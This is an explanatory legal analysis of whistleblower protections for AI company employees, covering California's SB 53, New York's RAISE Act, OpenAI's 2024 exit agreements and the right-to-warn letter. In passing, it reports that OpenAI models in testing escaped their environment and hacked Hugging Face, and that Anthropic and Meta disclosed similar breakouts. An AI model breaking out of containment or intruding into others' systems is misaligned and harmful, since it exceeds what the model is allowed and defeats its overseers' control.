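# Whistleblower protection for AI company employees: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the 2024 right-to-warn letter

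## How whistleblower law works and which AI companies these laws reach

Whistleblower law forbids employers to punish workers who report certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger. The United States has no single whistleblower statute for every worker, so protection depends on the state, the industry and the subject of the report. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has protected some employees of the companies that train the largest AI models when those employees report a risk of catastrophe. New York's frontier AI safety law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in 2027. Legislators dropped the whistleblower section from the bill, leaving AI employees to rely on the state's general labour law.

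Both laws came after a June 2024 open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". In it, 13 current and former employees of AI companies asked the companies to let staff raise concerns about risk, and to let them do so publicly if internal routes fail.

### An exception to the ordinary rules of employment

Most American employees work "at will", so their employer can dismiss them at any time without giving a reason. People at AI companies also commonly sign confidentiality agreements, and the company can sue if they breach them. An engineer who tells a regulator that a model failed a safety test therefore risks being fired and sued, even if the report is true. A whistleblower statute makes an exception to these rules, but only for certain people who report certain things to certain recipients.

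A whistleblower statute has to settle who may report, what they may report, to whom, and what they can claim if their employer retaliates. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, divides its analysis of the California law along the same lines. A worker generally has to meet all of the statute's conditions to be protected. A covered employee with covered information can lose protection by giving it to a journalist instead of an official, and a contractor may not be protected even when reporting to the right official.

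California mostly requires workers to have "reasonable cause to believe" what they report, which means the belief needs an objective basis but may turn out to be wrong. Without some allowance for error, few people would report anything, since an employee rarely knows everything the company does.

### California's general rule and the dangers it misses

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which long predates SB 53, protects whistleblowing employees in every industry. According to the text on FindLaw, an employee may report a suspected violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal regulation. The report may go to a government or law enforcement agency, to someone with authority over the employee, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The section also covers testimony to a public body holding an inquiry.

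The rule protects employees even when reporting problems is part of their job, as it is for safety staff. An employer may not punish someone because it expects them to report, because they refused to take part in illegal activity, or because they are related to a whistleblower. An employee who suffers retaliation may get the job back along with lost wages, according to a notice from CSUDH, a public university in California. The employer may also owe the employee a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation, and a court may add legal fees.

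Section 1102.5 does not stop an employer from acting against an employee who breaches the confidentiality of trade secrets. This exception could matter a good deal at an AI company, because developers may well regard test results and training methods as trade secrets. The whistleblower chapter of SB 53 has no matching exception.

More importantly, section 1102.5 protects only reports of legal violations, and LawAI points out that new kinds of AI risk often involve no clear violation. Suppose an engineer's tests suggest that a model can give expert help with a biological weapon, and managers decide to release it anyway. To be protected before 2026, the engineer would have needed reasonable cause to believe that the release broke a statute or regulation, and it may well have broken none. New York's general law, Labor Law section 740, already covered dangers to public health and safety.

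SB 53 narrows this gap in two ways. The direct one is a new protection for "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. They may report a danger arising from a catastrophic risk even if no one has broken a law. A catastrophic risk is, broadly, a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage.

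The other route is section 1102.5 itself. SB 53 places legal duties on AI developers, and any employee can report a breach of those duties under the older rule because it is a violation of law. If the engineer's company is a large developer and has published a safety framework that rules out such a release, going ahead would breach SB 53, and a colleague in sales could report it. The act expressly preserves this right for employees outside the covered group.

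The reach of the second route depends on how demanding the duties are, and an incident in July 2026 showed a limit. Two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for mandatory reporting. So an employee who had complained to the Attorney General about a missing incident report would have been wrong about the law. The employee might still have been protected if they had reasonable cause to believe the report was required, but the same mistake will be harder to defend now that the state has made its reading public. A report about the intrusion itself might fare better because breaking into another company's computers is a crime, although it is far from settled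 who commits that crime when a model acts unprompted.

### Which developers SB 53 reaches

SB 53 covers companies based on the models they train. The law's full text, archived in AGORA's collection of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A foundation model is a general-purpose model trained on broad data. The count includes the original training run and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company that adapts someone else's model seems to fall outside the definition unless its own computing exceeds that threshold. Because starting to train is enough, a company can be covered before it releases anything.

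A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. A frontier developer with little revenue of its own therefore qualifies if its parent company's revenue puts the combined total above that threshold.

| Duty or exposure under SB 53 | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers only |
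|---|---|---|
| No retaliation against covered employees, and no contract or policy that blocks their protected reports | Yes | |
| Notice to covered employees of their rights | Yes | |
| Reports of critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days | Yes | |
| No materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | |
| Anonymous internal reporting channel | | Yes |
| Published safety framework, and compliance with it | | Yes |
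| Civil penalty of up to $1 million for breaches of the transparency rules | | Yes |

The last row means that a smaller frontier developer that hides a critical safety incident breaks the law, and its employees may report the breach, but the $1 million penalty does not apply. Its employees also have no statutory right to an anonymous internal channel. They can report to a manager or colleague, who will know who they are, or to the government.

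Very few companies were certain to be over the thresholds when the law took effect. As of 26 January 2026, LawAI counted two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, and only OpenAI qualified as large. Other companies may also be over the thresholds, because outsiders have to estimate how much computing went into training a model. SB 53 requires developers to publish a model's release date, languages and intended uses, among other things, but not that figure.

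By late 2026 the January count was almost certainly too low. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 18 September, refers to recent incidents at "large frontier developers", in the plural. Anthropic and Meta had both disclosed breakouts similar to OpenAI's by then. The order names no companies, and the phrase is not a legal finding about Anthropic or Meta, but it suggests that the governor's office thinks the upper tier includes companies besides OpenAI. Meta and Google have revenues far above $500 million, so a single training run over the computing threshold is enough to subject either company to every duty in the table. A company whose revenue first passed $500 million during 2026 would move up only in January 2027, because the test uses revenue from the previous calendar year.

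*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the main design decisions still facing California. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the thresholds every year, starting with a report due by 1 January 2027, and to consider whether outsiders can verify which companies are covered. The whistleblower chapter uses the transparency chapter's definitions of both kinds of developer, so if legislators lower the computing threshold in those definitions, employees of the newly included companies will gain protection without a separate amendment.

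Until then, an employee may have trouble finding out whether the law covers their employer. The best practical clue is the required notice of rights. Not receiving one is only weak evidence that the employer isn't covered, since the company may have failed to send it or may not regard the employee as covered.

### Timeline, May 2024 to December 2026

- **May 2024.** News reports reveal that OpenAI's exit agreements threaten departing staff with the loss of vested equity, meaning shares or share-like units they have already earned, if they criticise the company.
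- **4 June 2024.** The 13 current and former AI employees publish their letter.
- **September 2024.** Newsom vetoes SB 1047, a broader AI safety bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. He then convenes an expert working group, whose task the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes as crafting a policy framework for frontier models.
- **June 2025.** The working group publishes its report.
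- **29 September 2025.** Newsom signs SB 53, also Wiener's bill. Late amendments had removed contractors from its whistleblower protections and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.
- **December 2025.** New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signs the RAISE Act.
- **January 2026.** SB 53 takes effect.
- **July 2026.** OpenAI's models hack Hugging Face.
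- **21 August 2026.** OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53.
- **31 August 2026.** The Legislature's session ends.
- **9 September 2026.** Newsom signs two laws on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405, both with OpenAI's support, as reported in Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).
- **18 September 2026.** Newsom orders a study of further amendments to the state's AI safety laws.
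- **November 2026.** Wiener wins election to Congress, as The Information's *California Sends AI Safety Lawmaker to Congress* reports. On 18 November the governor's office publishes the recommendations from the study.
- **December 2026.** SB 53's whistleblower chapter appears to stand as Newsom signed it.

### OpenAI's request and the 2026 session

OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it passed, but after the Hugging Face incident it called for the law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen 2026, *OpenAI Calls For California To Strengthen Its AI Safety Laws*). *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin 2026) reports that OpenAI proposed extending the law to frontier models still in training or evaluation and requiring developers to monitor those models for potential serious incidents. OpenAI defined these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another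 company's security and expose that company's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

None of these proposals concerns whistleblowers. The whistleblower chapter arguably already met the request on models in training, because its definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from a model's development as well as from its release.

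The request reached legislators ten days before the session closed. They passed dozens of AI and privacy bills on the final day, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), but there is no sign that any of them changed SB 53's whistleblower chapter. The worker protections in the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), an announcement from the last day for signing bills, cover issues such as automated dismissals and workplace surveillance. They help people whose employers use AI on them, rather than engineers who think their employer's model is dangerous. In mid-November, Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026) listed SB 53 and the two auditing laws as the state's current AI safety legislation and mentioned no amendment to SB 53.

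The plans for new legislation also leave out whistleblowers. Newsom's September order asked for advice on at least four subjects: auditors inside the laboratories, independent verification of company reports, a "kill switch" for frontier models, and a wider definition of the incidents that companies must report. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the resulting recommendations, which add baseline safety standards set by the state and a power to cap AI systems that design their own successors. The summary contains no proposal on whistleblowers.

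The wider incident definition could still help them indirectly. If companies had to report events like the Hugging Face hack, failing to report one would break the law, and any employee could report that failure under section 1102.5. The wider definition would not by itself enlarge the group of covered employees, because the whistleblower chapter defines a critical safety incident separately from the transparency chapter. Legislators would have to amend both definitions.

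None of this is likely to happen quickly. California bills ordinarily take effect the January after they pass, as Moses notes, and an earlier start generally requires a two-thirds vote or another special procedure. An amendment passed in the 2027 session would normally bind developers from January 2028.

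## OpenAI's exit agreements and what the law now says about such contracts

A non-disparagement clause forbids a person from criticising a company, even when the criticism reveals nothing confidential. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to accept such a clause for life in exchange only for equity they had already earned. Under the first principle of the right-to-warn letter, AI companies would give up agreements that forbid criticism over risk and would not punish such criticism by interfering with anyone's vested benefits.

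### What departing staff had to sign

OpenAI's exit agreement became public on 17 May 2024. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the company's team on controlling future superintelligent systems, had resigned that week, and outsiders wondered why former employees said so little about OpenAI. Piper (2024), who had seen the agreement, reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that it barred former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. They could not explain their silence either, because even acknowledging that the agreement existed would breach it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity.

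OpenAI staff often received most of their expected pay as equity, and they tended to regard vested equity as already theirs. On 22 May Vox published company documents showing how they could lose it. A holding company managed the equity, which was issued as "units". Under the holding company's incorporation documents, a departing employee's vested units would be cancelled unless the employee signed a general release, a promise not to bring legal claims, within 60 days. OpenAI put the non-disparagement terms in the exit papers alongside the release.

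Most departing employees signed OpenAI's exit papers. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven days. One employee asked for another week to review them, but OpenAI insisted on the deadline. Another asked for two more weeks, and a company representative replied that not signing could affect the employee's equity.

One former employee refused to sign the first agreement and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then sent new papers, this time threatening to exclude him from future tender offers unless he signed. Staff depended on these company-run sales because OpenAI was private and they could not sell their units on a stock exchange. Someone shut out of every sale might never turn the units into money but would still own them, so OpenAI could truthfully say that it had never taken back anyone's equity.

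The agreement was vulnerable to legal challenge. A promise normally binds a person only if the other side gives something in return, and the document listed only the employee's own vested units. OpenAI could have argued that the holding company's rules allowed it to withdraw the units, so letting employees keep them did give them something. Few employees would risk millions of dollars to test this in court. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

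Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who joined OpenAI in 2022, left in 2024 without signing its exit agreement. The equity he risked was worth about $2 million, according to TIME, and he estimated that it was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. By refusing to sign, he kept his right to criticise the company, but a confidentiality agreement from when he was hired still barred him from revealing its secrets. Piper first reported that he had given the equity up, but OpenAI's later statements imply that he kept it.

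### OpenAI's apology and the signatures

After Piper's article appeared, OpenAI told her it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Sources close to the company told her this was a change from the policy as they had understood it. On 18 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged the provision and apologised, writing that he "did not know this was happening". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

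The documents Vox obtained made these accounts harder to accept. Altman had signed the holding company's incorporation documents on 10 April 2023. Those documents contained the 60-day rule, and they also let the company reduce a dismissed employee's vested units to zero at its own discretion and decide who could join a tender offer. Kwon had signed a separation letter that plainly stated the 60-day condition. Executives may sign documents without reading or remembering every clause, but that is a weaker defence for a short letter than for long incorporation papers. When Vox asked how the clauses had got there without Altman's knowledge, OpenAI did not answer directly.

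In April 2025, a group of former staff filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins. According to Fortune (2025), one of them, Todor Markov, who had by then joined OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, declared that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the practice. The jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026, but the verdict doesn't settle whether Markov was right, because the defence arguments reported in KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) concerned Musk's knowledge of the for-profit plans and his delay in suing.

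OpenAI changed its position within a week of the first article. On 22 May, Altman, Kwon and the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, took questions from staff, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). Lightcap had signed the non-disparagement agreement for the company. On 23 May, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also dropped the clause from its standard exit papers and released former staff from it, except those it had also promised not to disparage. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) therefore described the release as covering a majority of past employees.

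OpenAI made no firm promise about tender offers. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company didn't expect this to change. Outsiders also had difficulty telling who was free to speak. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, written soon afterwards, pointed out that few people had publicly confirmed their release from non-disparagement agreements.

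### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

Regulators may depend on employees to report wrongdoing, so a contract that keeps employees from contacting regulators can do more harm than one that only prevents public criticism. In July 2024, The Washington Post (2024) reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had filed a complaint about restrictions on contacting regulators with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates investment markets. The Post had obtained a letter about the complaint, dated 1 July, from the whistleblowers' lawyer to the SEC's chair.

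*Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), from the lawyer's firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, summarises the allegations. According to the complaint, OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC, and staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. The complaint also objected to secrecy about the allegedly unlawful agreements, and to terms that made employees give up the rewards Congress created for whistleblowers. The letter asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract containing a non-disclosure agreement, fine the company for each improper agreement and make it tell past and current staff about their right to report.

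In a letter to Altman dated 1 August, Republican senator Chuck Grassley asked for copies of the revised agreements (Grassley, 2024). He also asked how often employees had sought OpenAI's permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether the company had granted it. The answers would have shown whether OpenAI applied the alleged consent rule in practice. OpenAI had not yet supplied the records his staff had requested in July, according to a Washington Post story carried by the Press Herald (2024).

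In the same story, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had voided non-disparagement provisions for "all current and former employees" in May. The May announcement was narrower because it excluded mutual clauses. OpenAI may have extended the release in the meantime, or the spokesperson may have left out the exception.

No outcome of the SEC complaint appears to be public. OpenAI's current rules contradict the alleged consent requirement, since the Raising Concerns Policy that OpenAI (2026) adopted on 12 January 2026 lets staff report to an outside authority without telling the company first. The policy refers staff to the California Attorney General's hotline for breaches of SB 53. It also lists leaking to the media as an example of misconduct. When it announced the policy, OpenAI (2026) said confidentiality agreements still bar current and former employees from revealing trade secrets,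 except in protected disclosures.

A company can rewrite a policy like this at any time. AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, warns that internal policies create legally enforceable rights only if they do so explicitly and the employment contract doesn't disclaim them.

### What SB 53 forbids in a contract

SB 53's contract rules are in section 1107.1 of the Labor Code, which Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* reproduces. Subdivision (a) forbids a frontier developer to "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" a contract or policy that prevents a covered employee from reporting certain information. It covers reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities, anyone with authority over the employee, and other covered employees who have authority to investigate or correct the problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information shows a breach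 of the transparency chapter or a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk.

Subdivision (b) forbids contracts that prevent a covered employee from making a report protected by section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower rule. The ban therefore also covers reports about any violation of law and reports to state and local agencies.

Subdivision (a) forbids enforcing a contract as well as entering into one, so a developer could not now use an agreement signed in 2023 to block a report that the subdivision protects. Subdivision (b) mentions only entering into a contract, so it seems not to cover existing ones, although section 1102.5 separately bans policies that prevent such reports.

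OpenAI's 2024 agreement, as Piper described it, banned all criticism of the company. If the agreement made no exception for reports to officials, a frontier developer that asked a covered employee to sign it today would violate SB 53. The developer could fix this by adding a sentence that exempts protected reports. SB 53 would allow the rest of the clause to stand, because neither subdivision covers public criticism. A departing safety researcher could then tell the Attorney General that managers had ignored a dangerous test result, but would breach the contract by publishing an essay that called the company reckless, even if every fact in it were already public.

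In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety group. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at LawAI, said at the time that existing law protects Californians from being fired for reports to the government or within the company, but not for disclosures to private third parties or the press (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*).

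The ban on revealing that the agreement exists would also remain partly in force. A covered employee who had reasonable cause to believe that the agreement was illegal could report it to a government agency, and subdivision (b) would bar new contracts from forbidding such a report. SB 53 would not protect an employee who showed the agreement to a journalist, as someone evidently did in 2024.

### Whether cancelling equity would count as retaliation

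SB 53 does not mention equity clawbacks, as the San Francisco Public Press observes. Section 1107.1 forbids retaliation without listing which acts count as retaliation, so whether a clawback violates it depends on whom the company punishes and for what.

If a company cancelled a covered employee's vested units because she reported a catastrophic danger to the Attorney General, a court would probably call it retaliation, since losing millions of dollars in earned pay is at least as severe as a demotion. The awkward wording of subdivision (a) may also help her. Read literally, it bans a contract that "retaliates against a covered employee for disclosing" protected information, and a clause that cancels units after a report fits that description well.

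An employee's claim is less certain if she has already left the company. The definition of a covered employee depends on safety responsibilities, which she no longer has. A court might still protect her for reports she made while employed, because otherwise the company could wait until she resigned to retaliate. It would be harder to argue that the definition covers a report she made after leaving.

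Exclusion from a tender offer raises a further difficulty, because the employee would keep her units and her loss would depend on a sale that might never happen. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) warn that, under the whistleblower bills before Congress, a court might similarly treat the value of a private company's equity as speculative. They propose a sentence that would expressly make clawbacks a form of retaliation. California could add the same sentence to SB 53.

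These protections would not have helped Kokotajlo much. OpenAI threatened his equity because he refused to sign its exit agreement, whereas SB 53 forbids retaliation for disclosing information. He might have argued that section 1102.5, which lets employees refuse to take part in illegal activity, protected his refusal to sign an unlawful contract. That argument would no longer work once the company exempted protected reports, because the contract would then be lawful.

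Wage law might offer a better claim. Section 206.5 of California's Labor Code forbids employers to demand a release as a condition of paying wages already due. A former employee would still have to persuade a court that units in a private holding company count as wages and were due despite the conditions attached to them.

### What other rules add

The SEC's Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from telling the agency about a possible securities violation. It applies whatever the person's job, so it can help employees SB 53 doesn't cover. Sayidali and colleagues stress that imposing a silencing agreement is itself a violation, even if nobody stays silent because of it, and that one recent case led to an $18 million penalty. SB 53 also prohibits the contract itself, but section 1107.1 sets no fine for it and relies mainly on employees to sue. The SEC rule is limited to securities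 violations, and a dangerous model is not in itself one, although lying to investors about the danger could be.

Federal labour law also limits exit agreements. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the National Labor Relations Board held that an employer breaks the law merely by offering a severance agreement whose secrecy and non-disparagement terms broadly restrict employees' labour rights. These include the right to discuss pay and working conditions with colleagues and, in many cases, with the public. The rule could cover a group of engineers who complain that their exit terms are unfair, but it gives much less help to an engineer who warns that a model could assist in a biological attack, unless the warning is tied to the staff's own working conditions. The law also excludes supervisors and managers, who may know most about a company's safety decisions. The Board can reverse its precedents when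 its membership changes.

California's limits on secrecy clauses come closest to a right to speak publicly. Since 2022 the state's Silenced No More Act has barred separation agreements from prohibiting the disclosure of information about unlawful acts in the workplace. The act doesn't restrict who may receive the information, so it covers disclosures to journalists. An employer may still ask for a non-disparagement clause if the agreement states that the employee keeps the right to disclose such information. The employer must also tell the employee that they may consult a lawyer and give them at least five business days to do so. OpenAI's seven-day deadline may have met that minimum.

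SB 53 may have made this older act more useful to AI employees. Large frontier developers must now follow their published safety frameworks, so a departing employee could argue that a failure to do so is an unlawful act, which an exit agreement can't stop them from disclosing. This argument is untested. Legislators wrote the act mainly to address harassment and discrimination, and a court may doubt that skipping a model evaluation is an unlawful act "in the workplace". The act also lets employers protect trade secrets and other confidential information that doesn't involve unlawful acts. It doesn't cover dangers that involve no unlawful act, and the letter's signatories were especially worried about these.

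### How much of the first principle is law

California has enacted the part of the first principle that concerns reports to officials and managers, but only for covered employees of frontier developers. Older rules protect some other reports and some public statements, mostly about illegal conduct or working conditions. No rule discussed here gives AI employees a general right to criticise their company in public over risk. SB 53 also does not expressly ban companies from interfering with vested benefits, as the principle would.

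OpenAI ended the practice because of press coverage and pressure from staff. Before SB 53 passed, *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) pointed out that the company's promise had not changed the law, so other AI companies could propose similar terms. The paper said courts might refuse to enforce such terms against genuine whistleblowers, but the threat of a lawsuit could still keep people quiet. SB 53 reduces that problem for covered employees by requiring developers to notify them of their rights, since people who know a clause cannot block a report are less likely to obey it. The notice doesn't help an employee who wants to warn the public about a lawful but dangerous decision.

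A frontier developer could probably still include a lifelong non-disparagement clause in an exit agreement today. It would need to offer something of value in return, such as severance pay, and to exempt protected reports, information about unlawful acts and discussion of working conditions. The clause could then bar a departing researcher from ever saying publicly that the company takes too many risks with its models.

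## The right-to-warn letter and its four principles

By the time the right-to-warn letter appeared on 4 June 2024, OpenAI had already apologised for its exit agreements and begun releasing former staff from them. These steps dealt with part of the letter's first principle. The other three principles mostly concern confidential information, which includes much of what an employee knows about a model's dangers.

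Thirteen people signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees. Five of them, Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, had left the company and signed by name. The other six, four current employees and two former ones, signed anonymously. The remaining two signatories were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there and had previously been at Anthropic. Three prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

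Nanda was the only current employee of these companies to sign by name. He said he had no complaint about his current or former employers and wanted to make clear that the letter wasn't only about OpenAI. All four current OpenAI employees who signed stayed anonymous, which suggests they feared retaliation but doesn't show that the fear was justified.

### The argument and how well it holds up

The signatories started from the premise that AI companies know things about their systems' abilities, safeguards and risks that outsiders don't. There is good evidence that companies publish little. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by Newsom's expert working group, cites a 2024 index that scored 14 developers on transparency. They averaged 47% for information about risks and 31% for information about reducing them. These scores don't measure how much the companies know, and the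 working group thought developers could not fully understand their models' risks alone.

Kokotajlo said on a podcast that people could understand the dangers of highly capable AI without OpenAI's secrets, according to Gazetteer SF. Inside knowledge matters more for understanding specific failures. Months before OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives replied that tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter in which twenty House Democrats recounted this exchange, citing The New York Times.

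The signatories also argued that companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and that special corporate structures can't fix this. OpenAI responded that 92% of Fortune 500 companies used its products and wouldn't subscribe if the products were unsafe, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI colleagues warn race for AI could lead to 'human extinction'*. But customers have less reason to leave when a product works well for them and endangers someone else.

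OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, but he returned five days later after most of the staff threatened to quit. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* notes that the company's commercial prospects could make employees' equity worth millions. The episode supports the signatories' doubts about corporate governance, but it also suggests that many employees share the company's financial incentives.

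The signatories said companies had only weak duties to share risk information with governments and none to share it with civil society. This was broadly true in the United States in 2024, when companies' commitments were mostly voluntary. Hilton gave the example of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's own plan for managing severe risks. He argued that if managers left too little time for the required tests, employees could complain only to OpenAI. SB 53 has since made such frameworks binding on large frontier developers, so part of this argument is out of date.

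Employees could fill the information gap, but the signatories said broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the company. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI employee who founded the AI evaluation group METR, also considered these agreements among the main obstacles to criticism. In comments that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *OpenAI #8*, she mentioned two other pressures, which better contracts wouldn't remove: companies' informal power over researchers and their colleagues, and researchers' wish to be seen as neutral experts.

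The signatories feared retaliation too. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, said the company had officially warned him for sending the board a memo about poor security. He said it later told him that the memo was why it fired him instead of warning him again. OpenAI said it fired him for a leak, and Mowshowitz cautions that only Aschenbrenner's side is public.

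The signatories' last argument was that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", while many AI risks were not yet regulated. This fairly described California's section 1102.5, but other American laws go further. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) lists several that protect warnings about danger even if nobody has broken the law. One covers federal employees and another covers railway workers. Neither would have helped the signatories, but these laws show that protecting reports of lawful dangers was not new.

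### What the principles ask for

The signatories addressed their principles to companies rather than legislators. In his commentary *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders explains which information each principle covers. He counts anything non-public about a company as confidential. Trade secrets and other intellectual property are a narrower category, consisting of technical information that would help another organisation copy the company's systems.

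| Principle | What the company would promise | Information, as Saunders reads it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No agreements against criticism over risk, and no interference with vested benefits in response to it | Public facts and personal opinions | The criticism must concern risk |
| 2 | A verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation | Confidential information | The information must relate to a concern about risk |
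| 3 | A culture of open criticism, with freedom to raise concerns inside the company or publicly | Confidential information other than intellectual property and trade secrets | Trade secrets and other intellectual property stay protected |
| 4 | No retaliation for publishing confidential information about risk after other processes have failed | All confidential information | Staff must first use an adequate anonymous process if one exists, and avoid unnecessary disclosure |

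All four principles cover current and former employees. Under the second principle, Saunders wants a concern to reach the board and outside bodies at the same time, so that managers can't suppress it. A phone line to one director who can identify the caller would not be enough. The independent organisation would keep the details confidential but could announce that it had received several concerns and thought the company was acting irresponsibly.

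Research on earlier whistleblowers gives some support to the request for anonymity. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines cases from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020 and recommends anonymous reporting, along with legal protection, advice and financial rewards, which the signatories did not request. Because the study covers people who did speak up, it can't show how many others stayed silent for lack of an anonymous channel.

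The fourth principle has conditions that summaries often leave out. The signatories accepted that once staff have an adequate anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent organisation, they should use it first. Until that route exists, employees "should retain their freedom" to go public. Saunders imagines an employee, Eve, whose company promises to answer concerns within 30 days. She reports a concern, hears nothing by the deadline and then speaks to a reporter, revealing as little confidential information as possible. He would not defend her if she instead ignored a working process and posted intellectual property on Twitter.

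The fourth principle doesn't repeat the third's protection for trade secrets. Saunders applies the fourth principle to all confidential information, so an employee could apparently reveal a trade secret as a last resort if the warning depended on it.

The third and fourth principles can also conflict. An employee might want to reveal that managers ignored a worrying test result, without explaining how the model works. She could tell the public immediately under Saunders's reading of the third principle, but under the fourth she would first have to use the anonymous process if an adequate one existed. Saunders acknowledged that the principles were "not fully precise", and a company that adopted them would have to settle this point.

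### The companies' answers and the main objections

OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". It pointed to an anonymous hotline for staff and to a safety committee led by board members and company safety leaders. According to Fox Business, it also agreed with the letter's call for government regulation, although regulation is not among the four principles. OpenAI did not say whether it would adopt the principles.

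The hotline had opened in April 2024, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. It offered anonymity, but an internal hotline doesn't by itself give staff the outside recipients that the second principle requires. In reply to OpenAI's statement, Ziegler said that outsiders could not easily tell how seriously the company took its safety commitments. Google declined to comment.

The sharpest criticism came from Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, whose remarks Mowshowitz reproduces. Achiam agreed that whistleblower protections were necessary, but he thought the letter would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose confidential information and would damage trust inside the labs. He argued that leaders had let staff discuss catastrophic risk openly on the understanding that staff would keep company secrets. If safety researchers reserved the right to reveal those secrets, he thought,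 product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings.

Amanda Askell of Anthropic answered that colleagues asked for her views on launches even though she might delay them, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her experience shows that people will put up with internal dissent, but it is weaker evidence that they would be as open with someone who might later speak to a reporter.

"Carte blanche" overstates what the signatories wanted, given the conditions in the fourth principle. But Achiam found a real weakness, since the signatories never said who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed. A response deadline like the one in Saunders's example would settle some cases, but not those where the company replies on time and the employee thinks the answer is evasive. Saunders wanted companies not to retaliate against staff who claim that the process has failed, which leaves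 the initial judgement to the employee. Under a whistleblower statute, a court can later examine whether the employee's belief was reasonable, but the signatories proposed no comparable review.

Mowshowitz didn't accept the "carte blanche" charge, but he still thought the fourth principle went too far, and he doubted that any company's promise not to retaliate would be credible. He preferred that companies adopt only the first three principles. In an extreme case, an employee could break confidentiality and accept the consequences, though he thought companies should at least not sue or blacklist such people. That approach would discourage careless leaks, but employees with the gravest warnings could still be fired. The signatories wanted a fallback partly because a company has less reason to build a good internal process if employees can do nothing when it doesn't.

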